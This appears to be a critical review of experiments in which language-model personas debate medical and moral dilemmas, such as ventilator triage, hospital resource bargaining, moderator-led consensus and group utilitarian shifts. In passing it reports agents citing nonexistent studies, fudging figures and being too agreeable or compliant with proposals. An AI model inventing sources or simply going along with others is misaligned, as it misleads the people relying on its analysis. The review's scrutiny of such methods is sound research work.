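In each debate, the personas make opening statements, rebut one another, and then vote by secret ballot. Secrecy prevents them from copying one another's votes, although they have already read one another's arguments. The system logs every line, so anyone can replay the debate.

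The dilemma comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. There are 32 ventilators for 58 eligible patients, so 26 people must go without. The panel has to choose one of four fixed rules, which the personas cannot amend or bargain over:

- Dynamic prognosis gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and reassesses them every 48 hours. If a patient's outlook collapses, staff take the ventilator away and give it to someone else.
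- The weighted lottery also ranks patients by prognosis, but breaks ties with a lottery that slightly favours people from deprived areas and staff of the National Health Service (NHS).
- One-shot allocation ranks patients by prognosis once. After that, a patient keeps the ventilator unless treatment becomes futile.
- The essential-worker boost is dynamic prognosis with extra points for essential workers.

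Both panels had a consequentialist, a front-line intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. One, called the care panel here, also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The other, called the legal panel, had a deontologist and a legal arbiter instead.

### Who voted for what

| Persona | Care panel | Legal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Weighted lottery |
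| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Weighted lottery |
| Disability-rights advocate | Weighted lottery | Weighted lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Weighted lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Weighted lottery | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Weighted lottery | (absent) |
| Deontologist | (absent) | One-shot allocation |
| Legal arbiter | (absent) | Weighted lottery |

The weighted lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate belonged to both majorities.

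In the care panel, the advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator from a patient who already had one. They also suspected hidden bias in the prognosis scores and liked the lottery's allowance for deprivation. The Catholic bioethicist thought active withdrawal came too close to "intentional killing". The nurse and the consequentialist disagreed with all this and argued that dynamic prognosis would save more lives overall and that safeguards could make it humane.

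In the legal panel, the legal arbiter argued that dynamic prognosis and the essential-worker boost might breach UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The nurse and the consequentialist now voted for the lottery. The nurse cited the legal consequences of withdrawing a ventilator for reallocation, and the consequentialist cited lawsuits, lost public trust and moral injury to staff (the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience). The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to one-shot allocation, joining the deontologist, because duty and good character forbid disconnecting one patient to benefit another.

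Zohny's abstract reports that four continuing personas changed their final positions. The vote tables show three, because the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

The consequentialist's change is the easiest to reconcile with its theory. A consequentialist who learns that a policy will bring lawsuits and drive people away from hospitals should think less of it, so this persona could reach different verdicts in the two debates by applying the same principle. The nurse's change is similar. The virtue ethicist's is harder to explain, since the legal panel gave it no obvious new fact about what a person of good character would do. The deontologist may have persuaded it, or it may have had no firm view.

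The votes are hard to interpret because three of the four rules (dynamic prognosis, the weighted lottery and one-shot allocation) would connect the same 32 patients to ventilators on the first day, except where patients tie. If doctors sort patients into a few broad bands, many will tie and the lottery will matter. If they use a fine-grained score, ties will be rare, and the advocate and the care ethicist will have voted for a rule that depends almost entirely on the prognosis scores they distrusted.

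The rules differ mainly in whether a ventilator can be withdrawn from a patient who gets worse and given to a healthier patient who arrives later. Dynamic prognosis allows this, and one-shot allocation forbids it. The text of the weighted lottery does not mention withdrawal, but the personas assumed that it ruled withdrawal out, and much of their support for it depended on that assumption.

If the assumption is right, the panels differed on withdrawal despite their matching four-to-two results. The care panel opposed withdrawal by four votes to two, with the nurse and the consequentialist in favour. The legal panel opposed it unanimously, because all six members voted for either the lottery or one-shot allocation. The virtue ethicist's change also looks smaller, since it moved from a rule it took to forbid withdrawal to one that expressly forbids it. If the assumption is wrong, the arbiter's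 legal objection to dynamic prognosis also applies to the winning policy. A hospital would have to settle this before adopting the panels' choice. Separate votes on withdrawal and on how to break ties would have settled it within the debate.

### What a single debate per panel can establish

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's headline conclusion is that who is in the room "changes everything". Giovannelli and Kent provide some independent support for a weaker claim, that a new member can change the views of those already present. They ran debates between two agents with opposed philosophical outlooks, then added a third. The final beliefs of all the agents, including the original two, became more tightly clustered. Giovannelli and Kent attribute this to the third agent attacking both existing positions from a different angle.

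Zohny's comparison can't show which newcomer had an effect, or why, because the legal arbiter and the deontologist replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist at the same time. Running four panels, one for each combination of old and new members in the two seats, would separate the effects of the two changes.

The legal arbiter also differs from the other personas because it contributes claims about what the law is, whereas a deontologist, for example, contributes a moral outlook. Anyone on the care panel could have used that legal information, whatever their ethical theory. An easy test would be to add the arbiter's advice to the scenario text and run the care panel again. If the nurse and the consequentialist then voted for the lottery, the information alone would have been enough to change their votes. It would also be worth asking a human lawyer whether the advice was right,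 because Zohny reports that the personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist and fudged figures on quality-adjusted life years, a standard measure of health benefit.

The bigger problem is that Zohny ran each panel once. The nurse "switched" only in the sense that two separate runs of o3 with the same persona file gave different votes, and at a temperature of 0.7 the votes could differ even if the panel stayed the same.

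Repeated runs of other systems show that the worry is serious. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested a small, 8-billion-parameter model that places medical orders in patient records. The model ran five times on each task at the same temperature of 0.7, and in all 43 groups of runs that involved ordering, the set of orders varied. ADEPT's votes are probably more stable than this, because choosing one of four policies leaves much less room for variation than filling in doses and codes, and o3 is a far stronger model, but nobody knows how much more stable they are.

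*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is a closer comparison. It describes a simulated spine surgery department with seven agents, mostly running on DeepSeek V4 Pro in October 2026. The agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and one of them, the chair, decided what to do. Bai and colleagues generated the case reports and risk assessments once and replayed them word for word in every run, changing only the instructions to the chair and its deputy. These instructions gave the chair an autocratic, avoidant or consultative persona, or no persona as a control. Each version went through every case three times.

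The chair decided to operate at once in 93% of runs with an autocratic persona, 2% with an avoidant one and 57% with none. This is much better evidence than ADEPT's that instructions to one member can change a group's decision, because the chair saw the same case evidence under each persona and the runs were repeated. But even without a persona, the chair gave the same ruling in all three runs in only half the cases. For a 75-year-old man whose walking had declined over two years, it chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and further tests in the third, all on identical evidence.

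These figures allow a rough calculation for ADEPT. In the control runs, the chair's first two rulings differed in 40% of cases. If each of ADEPT's four continuing personas also voted differently in 40% of repeated debates, independently of the others, three or more would change their votes about 18% of the time without any change of membership. With the autocratic chair, the first two rulings differed in 15% of cases, and at that rate the chance is only about 1%. Three changed votes could therefore be strong or rather weak evidence of a membership effect, depending on a rate that Zohny did not measure. The personas also read the same transcript, so one unusual argument might move several of them together, which would make three changes by chance more likely than calculated here.

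Repeating the debates would show how often the nurse votes for dynamic prognosis on each panel. If she did so in 18 of 20 care-panel debates and 3 of 20 legal-panel debates, few people would doubt that membership mattered, whereas with counts of 12 and 9, the switch that Zohny observed would look like noise. Researchers could generate the continuing personas' opening statements once and replay them in every debate, as Bai and colleagues did with their case reports, so that the panels would differ only from the moment the newcomers spoke. Twenty debates per panel would be manageable, since each consists of about eighteen contributions, three from each persona. A handful of runs would not be enough. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulated the jury from the film with GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, ran each of its conditions three times and still described its findings as directional only.

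The agreement between the two panels may not mean that the weighted lottery is a robust choice. Zohny concedes that two debates are too few to show this, and that o3's own tendency to favor the lottery may explain the shared majority. If o3 produced a majority for the lottery in 80% of debates regardless of who sat on the panel, two panels would both choose it by chance 64% of the time.

Bai and colleagues met the same problem. All three runs agreed in 85% of cases with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant one, compared with 50% in the control. This doesn't show that the chairs were more reliable, because a chair that nearly always gives the same ruling will agree across runs even if it ignores the details of the case. Random rulings in the same proportions would have agreed in 81% and 86% of cases. In the case of the 75-year-old man, the autocratic chair chose the same operation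 three times and never mentioned the excess fluid in his brain, a possible cause of his symptoms. The obvious control for ADEPT would be to ask o3 many times, with no persona and no debate, which of the four rules it prefers. Running the same files on other companies' models would then show whether the preference comes from o3 or from the personas.

The explanations for the votes are less certain than the votes themselves, which anyone can count. Zohny had another language model do the first analysis of the transcripts. A model asked what changed between two transcripts will probably produce a coherent explanation. The explanation that the arbiter's legal warning swayed the nurse is coherent, but it relies on the reasons the nurse gave, which may not be what caused the vote. Bai and colleagues also used a model to code part of their transcripts, but that model was not told which persona the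 chair had, and its codes matched a second model's on 91% of the items in a sample. A similar check would be easy to add to ADEPT, for example by asking coders to identify each persona's main reason without telling them which panel it came from.

### A map of the arguments

Zohny replies to some of these doubts by saying that ADEPT was meant to map a disagreement, showing where values align or conflict and which arguments are decisive. He says it was never meant to find the correct answer.

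This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can tell whether the weighted lottery is right. It also protects part of the study from the problem of random variation, because one debate is enough to find an argument. If a single transcript contains the argument that reallocating ventilators will injure the staff who have to disconnect patients, a committee can consider it whether or not it would come up in the next run.

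A single run is not enough to show which arguments decide the outcome, because that is a causal claim and needs repeated runs just as a claim about votes does. A single run may also miss some arguments. An argument that comes up in one debate out of five has an 80% chance of being missing from any one transcript, but only about an 11% chance of being missing from ten pooled transcripts. For a committee that wants to know what it has overlooked, pooling several runs of the same panel might be as useful as changing the panel's members.

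The choice of personas also limits what the map covers. Zohny notes that without an Indigenous health advocate, for example, certain injustices might never come up. He also asks who decides whether a persona represents its viewpoint fairly, and suggests peer review of the persona files. Review seems particularly important for stakeholder personas. A philosopher can compare a Kantian persona with Kant's books, but disabled people disagree among themselves, so whoever writes a single advocate file has to pick one position or blur several.

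How much of the decision a file fixes in advance also matters. Bai and colleagues wrote each persona twice, as rules of conduct and as a description of character that mentioned no treatments or procedures. The character descriptions kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on immediate operations and 76% of the avoidant persona's. Only the rules made the chair ignore warning signs or push the decision onto the patient's family. ADEPT's files contain decision criteria and forbidden moves, so they are closer to rules. If a deontologist's criteria already exclude disconnecting one patient to save another, its vote for one-shot allocation mostly reflects the file rather than the debate.

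### Students in discussion with ethical agents

Zohny suggests that hospital boards and ethics committees could use ADEPT to stress-test their decisions. His two debates involved only AI agents, so they provide no evidence about whether people would benefit. Some evidence comes from education, where several groups have built debating agents for students. For example, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) designed an ethics tutor in which agents based on Kant and Aquinas debate agents based on Mill and Bentham.

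*Ethics Training Agents* put people and agents in the same discussion. The researchers, most of them at KAIST in South Korea, recruited 45 science and engineering undergraduates and divided them into 15 groups of three. Three GPT-4o agents joined each group, one each for care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics, which here meant an emphasis on feasible solutions. A fourth agent kept time, assigned speaking turns and summarised the ideas. The researchers presented the debating agents as fellow students so that participants would challenge them rather than defer to them. They set the temperature to 0 to reduce invented references and differences between sessions.

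Each group spent about an hour on Memora, a fictional contact lens that records what its wearer sees and can help identify familiar faces. The members listed the people it would affect, wrote product reviews from assigned viewpoints, picked out the main ethical problems and proposed solutions.

The students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after. Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for ability to reason about consequences. These effects are very large but hard to interpret, because there was no control group and the questionnaire asked students whether they agreed, for example, that product and AI design often raise ethical issues. People who have just spent an hour discussing the ethical issues of a product are likely to agree with that even if no agents were involved.

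On a four-point scale, the students rated one another's contribution at 3.31 on average and the agents' at between 2.91 and 3.03. The gap was widest for diversity, where the students averaged 3.06 and the agents 2.28 to 2.39, even though the researchers had included the agents to add different perspectives. This may be partly because the questions asked about creative and unexpected ideas, and an agent that reliably mentions excluded groups widens the discussion without surprising anyone. The three agents' ratings did not differ significantly from one another on any measure.

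Interviews show the panel's strengths and weaknesses more clearly. One student, while looking for solutions, began to wonder whether they would satisfy the care ethics agent. Another thought that social welfare students would feel discouraged in a real class full of engineers, whereas the agent kept raising its concerns. Zohny hopes a persona can do roughly the same for a committee.

But the students found the agents too agreeable. The agents tended to accept whatever a student proposed unless someone rejected an ethical value outright, and their different outlooks became less useful as the discussion went on. The students also wanted to know why an agent held its view but said they mostly got conclusions, probably in part because the researchers had limited each message to 150 characters. Some students asked for a way to see all of one agent's contributions together. ADEPT's longer statements,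 complete logs and separate rebuttal phase would suit the students better.

The agents also drew students' attention away from their human peers. Each student could question three agents and two human peers, so an even spread would have sent 60% of questions to agents. Agents received 79.7% (59 of 74), even though the students valued human answers more. The students explained that questioning a person might seem confrontational, while questioning an agent carried no such risk. One student who questioned an agent instead of a person estimated getting about 80% of the answer they wanted. The researchers conclude that agents should serve as "contestable prompts for deliberation" rather than sources of a correct answer, and they suggest asking participants to respond to at least one human peer before turning to an agent.

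## Settling a debate by negotiation, by a moderator's proposal or by a judge

ADEPT's personas could only vote on the policies they were given, but three systems from 2026 don't use fixed options. In one, two agents bargain over who gets what. In another, a moderator turns the agents' objections into a single proposal, which they accept or reject. In the third, a judge rules on every exchange of arguments, and an agent that loses an exchange must lower its confidence.

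### Bargaining over hospital beds

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. The hospital typically has three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 nursing hours a week and limited stocks of two drugs. The agents know each patient's condition, age, gender, race, social position, rough chance of survival and resource needs.

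Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024, using 50 groups of patients. For three rounds, two agents each proposed a complete allocation, justified it and criticised the other's. Before one of the agents replied, a search program found the five passages of a philosophical work that best fit the discussion and added them to that agent's prompt. The other agent received no passages. In half of the debates, this second agent was replaced by a biased one, which was told to put white, male, young and wealthy patients ahead of those with greater clinical need.

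They scored the final allocations on six measures, one for each framework. Most use need satisfaction, which is the share of the resources on a patient's list that the patient receives in any amount.

- Utilitarian (guided by John Stuart Mill): need satisfaction multiplied by the chance of survival, added up over all patients.
- Egalitarian (Ronald Dworkin): inequality in nursing hours, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same.
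- Rawlsian (John Rawls, who wanted social arrangements to benefit the worst-off as much as possible): the need satisfaction of the worst-served patient.
- Prioritarian (Derek Parfit, who set out the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people): the utilitarian sum, with extra weight for patients of low social and economic standing.
- Care ethics (Carol Gilligan): total need satisfaction, with extra weight for patients who are vulnerable, mainly because of age or gender.
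- Libertarian (Robert Nozick, who defended legitimate holdings against redistribution): the variation in need satisfaction between patients, with less variation counting as better.

The libertarian measure is a strange choice, since Nozick denied that a just distribution has to be equal. The main results also leave out the debates with libertarian guidance. For the other five frameworks, these are some of the guided agent's average scores against the unguided agent:

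| Guidance | Utilitarian measure (higher is better) | Inequality in nursing hours (lower is better) | Worst-served patient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.227 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.131 | 0.703 |

The guided agent did better on average than its partner on every measure, whichever book it used. But the books did not have the expected effects. Agents given Parfit or Gilligan did better on the utilitarian measure than agents given Mill, and agents given Rawls ranked fourth of five on the measure for the worst-served patient. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in prioritarian leaning, in line with earlier findings that language models lean politically left.

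The scoring may be a better explanation. It counts a patient's need for a drug as met after a single unit, so an agent can get credit for meeting most needs by spreading drugs and nursing hours thinly. The example group that Chaki and colleagues print has enough ventilators and surgical slots for everyone who needs one. The only unavoidable shortage is in intensive care, where five patients need beds and there are three. If the two who go without are those with four needs each, the worst-served patients score 0.75 and everyone else scores 1. A utilitarian agent that concentrates drugs on the patients most likely to survive loses points even on the utilitarian measure.

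Some of the care scores are also hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. The egalitarian agent's care score was 0.946, and need satisfaction cannot exceed 1, so the weights must add up to at least 0.946. When the biased agent faced the prioritarian one, its worst-served patient averaged 0.503, which should give a care score of roughly 0.48 or more, but the reported score is 0.167. Unless the patients or the weights changed between conditions, one of these figures is probably wrong.

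Chaki and colleagues' main claim is that fairness emerges from the exchange, because the agents' joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. The published averages cannot support this claim because they are given separately for each agent's final allocation, with none for a joint allocation or for the opening proposals.

In the debate that Chaki and colleagues print in most detail, bargaining made the allocation worse. The utilitarian agent opened with an allocation that respected the hospital's limits. By the second round, both agents agreed on who should get the beds, the ventilator and the surgery. But they kept adding units of one drug for some patients without taking enough from others, and ended with allocations of 50 and 53 units from a supply of 45. The worst-served patient's score fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Chaki and colleagues present this debate as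 a failure, and their statistical tests exclude allocations that break the limits.

The biased agent made only small concessions. In one debate it first gave four patients nothing. Its egalitarian opponent restored their care, and the biased agent then allowed them small amounts of drugs and nursing but no surgery. Rawlsian guidance did less to protect the worst-served patient, who averaged 0.061 in the biased agent's final allocations. The Rawlsian agent's own figure was 0.593, compared with 0.668 when its partner was unbiased. Chaki and colleagues call the main benefit "damage containment", which seems accurate.

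They also mention a joint final recommendation but do not explain how the agents reach one when they still disagree. The procedure for handling that disagreement could decide the outcome, as it can in a moral parliament.

### Whether Arrow's theorem applies

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of the following conditions. If everyone ranks A above B, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. There must be no dictator, a person whose preferences the group always follows.

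Arrow's theorem does not support Chaki and colleagues' inference that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. Its conditions apply to how a group forms its ranking and don't determine whether the option ranked first is fair. For example, a dictator with good judgment would violate the one that rules out dictatorship but could still allocate every bed fairly.

Chaki and colleagues write in one place that deliberation sidesteps Arrow's theorem and in another that it navigates the constraint without resolving it. "Sidesteps" is more accurate, because bargaining changes the conditions the theorem assumes. Arrow takes people's rankings as fixed, but debaters can change theirs, and if they all reach the same ranking, there is nothing left to combine. Arrow's rules also use only rankings, while the hospital measures use numbers that can be compared between patients, such as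 0.75 of one patient's needs against 0.25 of another's. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that adds up comparable numbers, as expected choiceworthiness does, although such a rule needs a common unit.

If the agents still disagree after the last round, the theorem applies to any rule that combines only their final rankings. The experiment has no such rule, so it does not test the theorem. Its failures occurred because the agents miscounted a drug and the biased agent followed a prompt that told it to be unfair.

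Chaki and colleagues also show that different theories can favour different allocations of the same goods. In their example of dividing a cake, the utilitarian gives all of it to Alex, who enjoys each extra slice more than the last, while the Rawlsian has to save some for Eli, who doesn't like cake but wants to be included. This is ordinary moral disagreement and doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

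### A moderator's proposal and a yes-or-no vote

*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) starts with a prompt that makes a model narrate a dilemma in the first person before deciding. The model introduces the protagonist, lists everyone with a stake, follows each option's consequences at least two steps ahead, states what is uncertain, and commits to a decision. On 100 everyday dilemmas, four models given an ordinary "think step by step" prompt named at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of answers. With the narrative prompt, that share fell to about 1% or less. A longer version of the ordinary prompt that asked for every relevant perspective reduced it to 3% or less, so a story isn't needed for much of the gain.

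The multi-agent version gives the narrative prompt to three agents representing the person deciding, the person most affected and a third party. In Maria's case, these might be Maria, Jo and Jo's husband. The agents state their positions, rebut one another and restate their positions. A moderator model then drafts a compromise, and each agent accepts it, rejects it or accepts it subject to a change. Finally, the moderator writes a new proposal that addresses all three agents' requests, and the agents vote yes or no.

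Cooper and Velásquez report that this raises consensus from 6% to 95%, and to 100% in a replication. The percentages count different things:

| Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6% | Debates in which all three agents agreed after choosing from a fixed list of actions |
| 9% | Debates in which all three agreed when they could also propose new actions |
| 0% | Debates in which all three accepted the moderator's first draft unchanged |
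| 95.1% | Unanimous debates among those that reached the final vote (78 of 82) |
| 98.4% | Individual yes votes in those 82 debates (242 of 246) |
| 92.1% | Unanimous debates among those that needed a final vote in the replication (35 of 38) |
| 100% | "Combined convergence" in the replication (60 of 60), which Cooper and Velásquez do not define |

The first five figures come from five scenarios written to produce conflict, including one about a whistleblower at a drug company and one about an engineer of self-driving cars. Cooper and Velásquez planned 100 debates with GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o as the agents. Eighteen produced no compromise for the agents to vote on, and the 95% excludes these. Counting them as failures gives 78%, which is a fairer comparison with the 6%. The increase is still very large, but it is harder for agents to arrive at the same action by themselves than to approve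 a text written to satisfy them.

The replication used 30 everyday dilemmas, with GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agents. In 22 of the 60 debates, all three agents agreed before a final vote was needed. The final vote was unanimous in another 35, so all three agreed in 57 debates, or 95%. The reported 100% may include debates where only two agents agreed.

Cooper and Velásquez take acceptance as a sign that the agents revised their positions once the moderator had addressed their objections. By their count, the final proposal addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requests. The four no votes came from agents such as the whistleblower's senior colleague and a future pedestrian, whose interests the proposals damaged. One would not expect this pattern if the agents were approving everything automatically, although four votes are very few.

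There is also evidence that the agents were simply compliant. Those running on GPT-4o were unanimous in all 42 of their votes. Consensus rose from 0% to 95% after the moderator revised the draft, but the agents had also lost the option of asking for changes. No agent had rejected the first draft outright, so they might well have passed it unrevised in a yes-or-no vote. Holding that vote would show how much the revision contributed.

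A later comparison gives further reason to doubt that the consensus rate measures good deliberation. Cooper and Velásquez ran the protocol on 30 new dilemmas, changing only the agents' prompt, with 60 debates for each prompt. Agents reached full consensus in 52% of debates with the narrative prompt, 63% with a simple instruction to think step by step, and 32% with a step-by-step prompt that another model had tried to improve. The difference between 52% and 63% could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the narrative prompt produced the agreement.

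Cooper and Velásquez respond that dissent under the narrative prompt was rare and came from suitable roles. Three of the five votes against came from an outside adviser whose job was to point out violations of principle. Five votes are too few to establish a pattern. Their standard also shifts awkwardly, because they treat near-unanimity as a success in the main experiment but judge the protocol by who dissents when the plain prompt produces more of it.

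Nobody rated the quality of the proposals, and the votes don't measure it. A moderator could win all three votes in Maria's case by proposing that she speak to Jo "when the time is right", which commits her to nothing. Raters who did not know how the agents had voted could check whether the final proposals were specific and better than the first drafts. Cooper and Velásquez themselves warn that agreement between agents is not the consent of the stakeholders they represent. The protocol also doesn't test whether reasons persuaded the agents, which some other experiments on debate try to do.

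### A judge with an adjustable ethical theory

In CHAL, the system built by Giovannelli and Kent, each agent keeps its beliefs in a graph. Definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a thesis. Each of these has a strength from 0 to 1, which works roughly like a probability. A claim cannot be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. The program calculates the strength of the thesis from the number of claims, n:

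thesis strength = average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

Suppose an agent argues that Maria should tell Jo, using three claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the thesis has a strength of 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. The strongest claim is that silence would wrong Jo. It depends on the assumption that Jo would want to know, which also has a strength of 0.8.

An update starts when another agent challenges part of the graph, in this case the assumption. The first agent can refute the challenge, concede or defer. A separate judge model, the adjudicator, then gives each side a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics, and combines each side's two scores using weights the user has chosen. One side wins if its combined score leads by at least a set threshold.

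The weights can change the ruling. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. The judge rules for the challenger if it considers only logic, and for the defender if it considers only ethics. With equal weights, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, so the exchange is unresolved.

If the challenger wins, the defender has to weaken its beliefs. For example, if it lowers the assumption to 0.4, the program also caps the dependent claim at 0.4, and the thesis falls to 0.425. If the defender wins, it may strengthen the belief it defended, and if the exchange is unresolved, it must add an uncertainty to its graph. The program also shows each agent which changes would raise its thesis strength most. In this example, dropping the weakened claim would raise it to 0.433, and adding a fourth claim of average strength would raise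 it to 0.453.

This formula favours theses with many claims. Ten claims at 0.6 give a thesis strength of 0.545, while two claims at 0.8 give only 0.533. A thesis with a single claim cannot exceed 0.5, however strong the claim is. This suits questions on which evidence accumulates, but in ethics a single consideration can be decisive, such as a competent patient's refusal of treatment.

Giovannelli and Kent tested the judge's settings on the question "Does free will exist?", with all agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini. One debater was an empiricist, who wants evidence from observation, and the other was a supernaturalist, who also accepts faith as a source of knowledge. Each setting had ten five-round debates, all starting from the same beliefs. The empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic or combined logic with deontology. The supernaturalist did better when the judge considered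 only deontology, although its arguments were similar. Giovannelli and Kent conclude that the judge is the main influence on a debate's outcome.

Part of that influence is built in, because an agent that loses a ruling has to weaken its beliefs regardless of how good the argument was. The test also varied how much ethics counted but never replaced one ethical theory with another. Whether free will exists is not a moral question, so it is unclear what it means to give an answer a deontological score.

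CHAL offers utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care and rule-utilitarian judges (a rule-utilitarian follows the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good). Giovannelli and Kent ran a debate on whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, but only once, with a rule-utilitarian judge. Repeating it from the same opening beliefs with a utilitarian and then a deontological judge would show how the judge's ethical theory affects the outcome.

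Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to read CHAL's thesis strengths as credences, because a thesis can end up strong either because its arguments are good or because the judge's standard favors it. CHAL at least makes that standard explicit. A judge model with no assigned theory still applies a standard, but nobody has chosen it or written it down.

### Keeping ethical schools apart

Bargaining, a moderator's draft and a judge's rulings all push agents to give up their starting positions. This is a problem if agents hold those positions only loosely, because a Kantian agent that drifts into generic moral advice after two turns will agree with almost anyone. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, try to prevent this drift in their ethics tutor.

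Each philosopher agent has a graph of beliefs and values with 34 entries on average, including six core beliefs that it cannot revise. Before an agent speaks, the program retrieves relevant material and deletes anything that breaks the rules set for its school, such as a rule against reducing morality to calculation. Each agent also has a list of weak points in the rival schools. Agents from the same school first agree on a common view and answer a moderator's questions about gaps in their reasoning. Then the two teams debate.

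Masłowski and Chudziak tested these parts on the trolley problem, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Midway through, the moderator introduced a complication, for example that the five people on the track are murderers and the one is a scientist who could cure cancer. Agents that could only look up philosophical texts applied their own theory in 51% of turns. This rose to 79% with the list of weak points, 90% with the belief graph, and 100% with both. With both, the agents also referred to their opponents' theories in 45% of turns, up from 5%.

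These are averages over two debates per version, and the measure is crude. A turn counts as faithful to a theory if it contains at least two of the theory's keywords, such as "duty" for Kant, so an agent could use the right words and still get Kant wrong. In the same study, a single model told students that Kant's ethics supports pulling the lever. Masłowski and Chudziak consider this a plain misreading, and none of the students noticed it.

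A pilot with 22 students offers weak evidence that real disagreement is useful for teaching. The students justified their answer to the trolley problem before and after reading either a debate or a single model's answer, and their arguments were scored out of 6 for complexity. Scores rose by 2.2 points for the five who read a debate between opposed schools and by 0.2 to 0.4 points for those who read a single model's answer. They fell by 0.29 points for the seven who read a debate between two kinds of virtue ethics. In separate tests, debates between two kinds of virtue ethics tended to drift into arguments about faith and reason. With groups this small, one or two unusual students could account for much of the difference.

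The tutor issues no verdict, so it doesn't matter that its agents never agree. On a panel that has to reach a verdict, fixed core beliefs would limit what debate could achieve. A Kantian agent could still accept a compromise or lose a vote, but no argument could make it give up a core belief, even a mistaken one.

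## Group discussion and the shift towards utilitarian answers

Agents without fixed beliefs can change their verdicts during a debate, and discussion itself may push them in one direction. Psychologists have found that after a discussion, groups of people are more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule and harming someone when this benefits more people overall. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) call this shift the utilitarian boost and report in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that language models show it too.

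### Judging alone and in groups

The experiment used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, which were released between September 2024 and April 2025 and have all since been superseded. The dilemmas came from a brain-imaging study that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. In each one, somebody can protect many people by harming one. Personal dilemmas involve direct harm. For example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, has no legal way to stop this, and considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

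A model judging alone wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Each copy then wrote a final argument and gave a rating in private, so it was no longer replying to a partner, although the whole discussion was still in its prompt.

Keshmirian and colleagues estimated the effect of discussion with a regression for ratings on an ordered scale. For any point k on the scale,

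log-odds(rating above k) = baseline(k, dilemma) + β × group

Here "group" is 1 for agents that took part in a discussion and 0 for agents that judged alone. Discussion multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^β, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

On personal dilemmas β was 0.635, which means discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9. If an agent judging alone had a 30% chance of giving the poisoning at least a 4, its chance after a discussion would be about 45%. On impersonal dilemmas β was −0.023, which is indistinguishable from no effect. For both kinds together, β was 0.31.

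The size of the shift varied a lot between models. These estimates are presumably for the personal dilemmas. The last column applies each estimate to the same hypothetical 30% chance.

| Model | β | Odds multiplied by | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
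| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

The effect of group size depends on the model. Across all the models, pairs shifted more than triads on personal dilemmas (0.74 against 0.55), but GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or four.

A higher rating also doesn't mean approval. When the models judged personal dilemmas individually, their average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the scale's midpoint of 4. A group can therefore raise its rating quite a lot and still disapprove of the doctor poisoning someone.

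The statistical evidence is strong for the models taken together and weaker for GPT-4.1. Agents in one discussion read the same transcript, so their ratings are not independent, but the regression groups ratings by dilemma rather than by discussion. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than reported. This hardly matters for the overall effect on personal dilemmas, which is 14 times its standard error, but it matters more for GPT-4.1, whose effect is only about three times its standard error.

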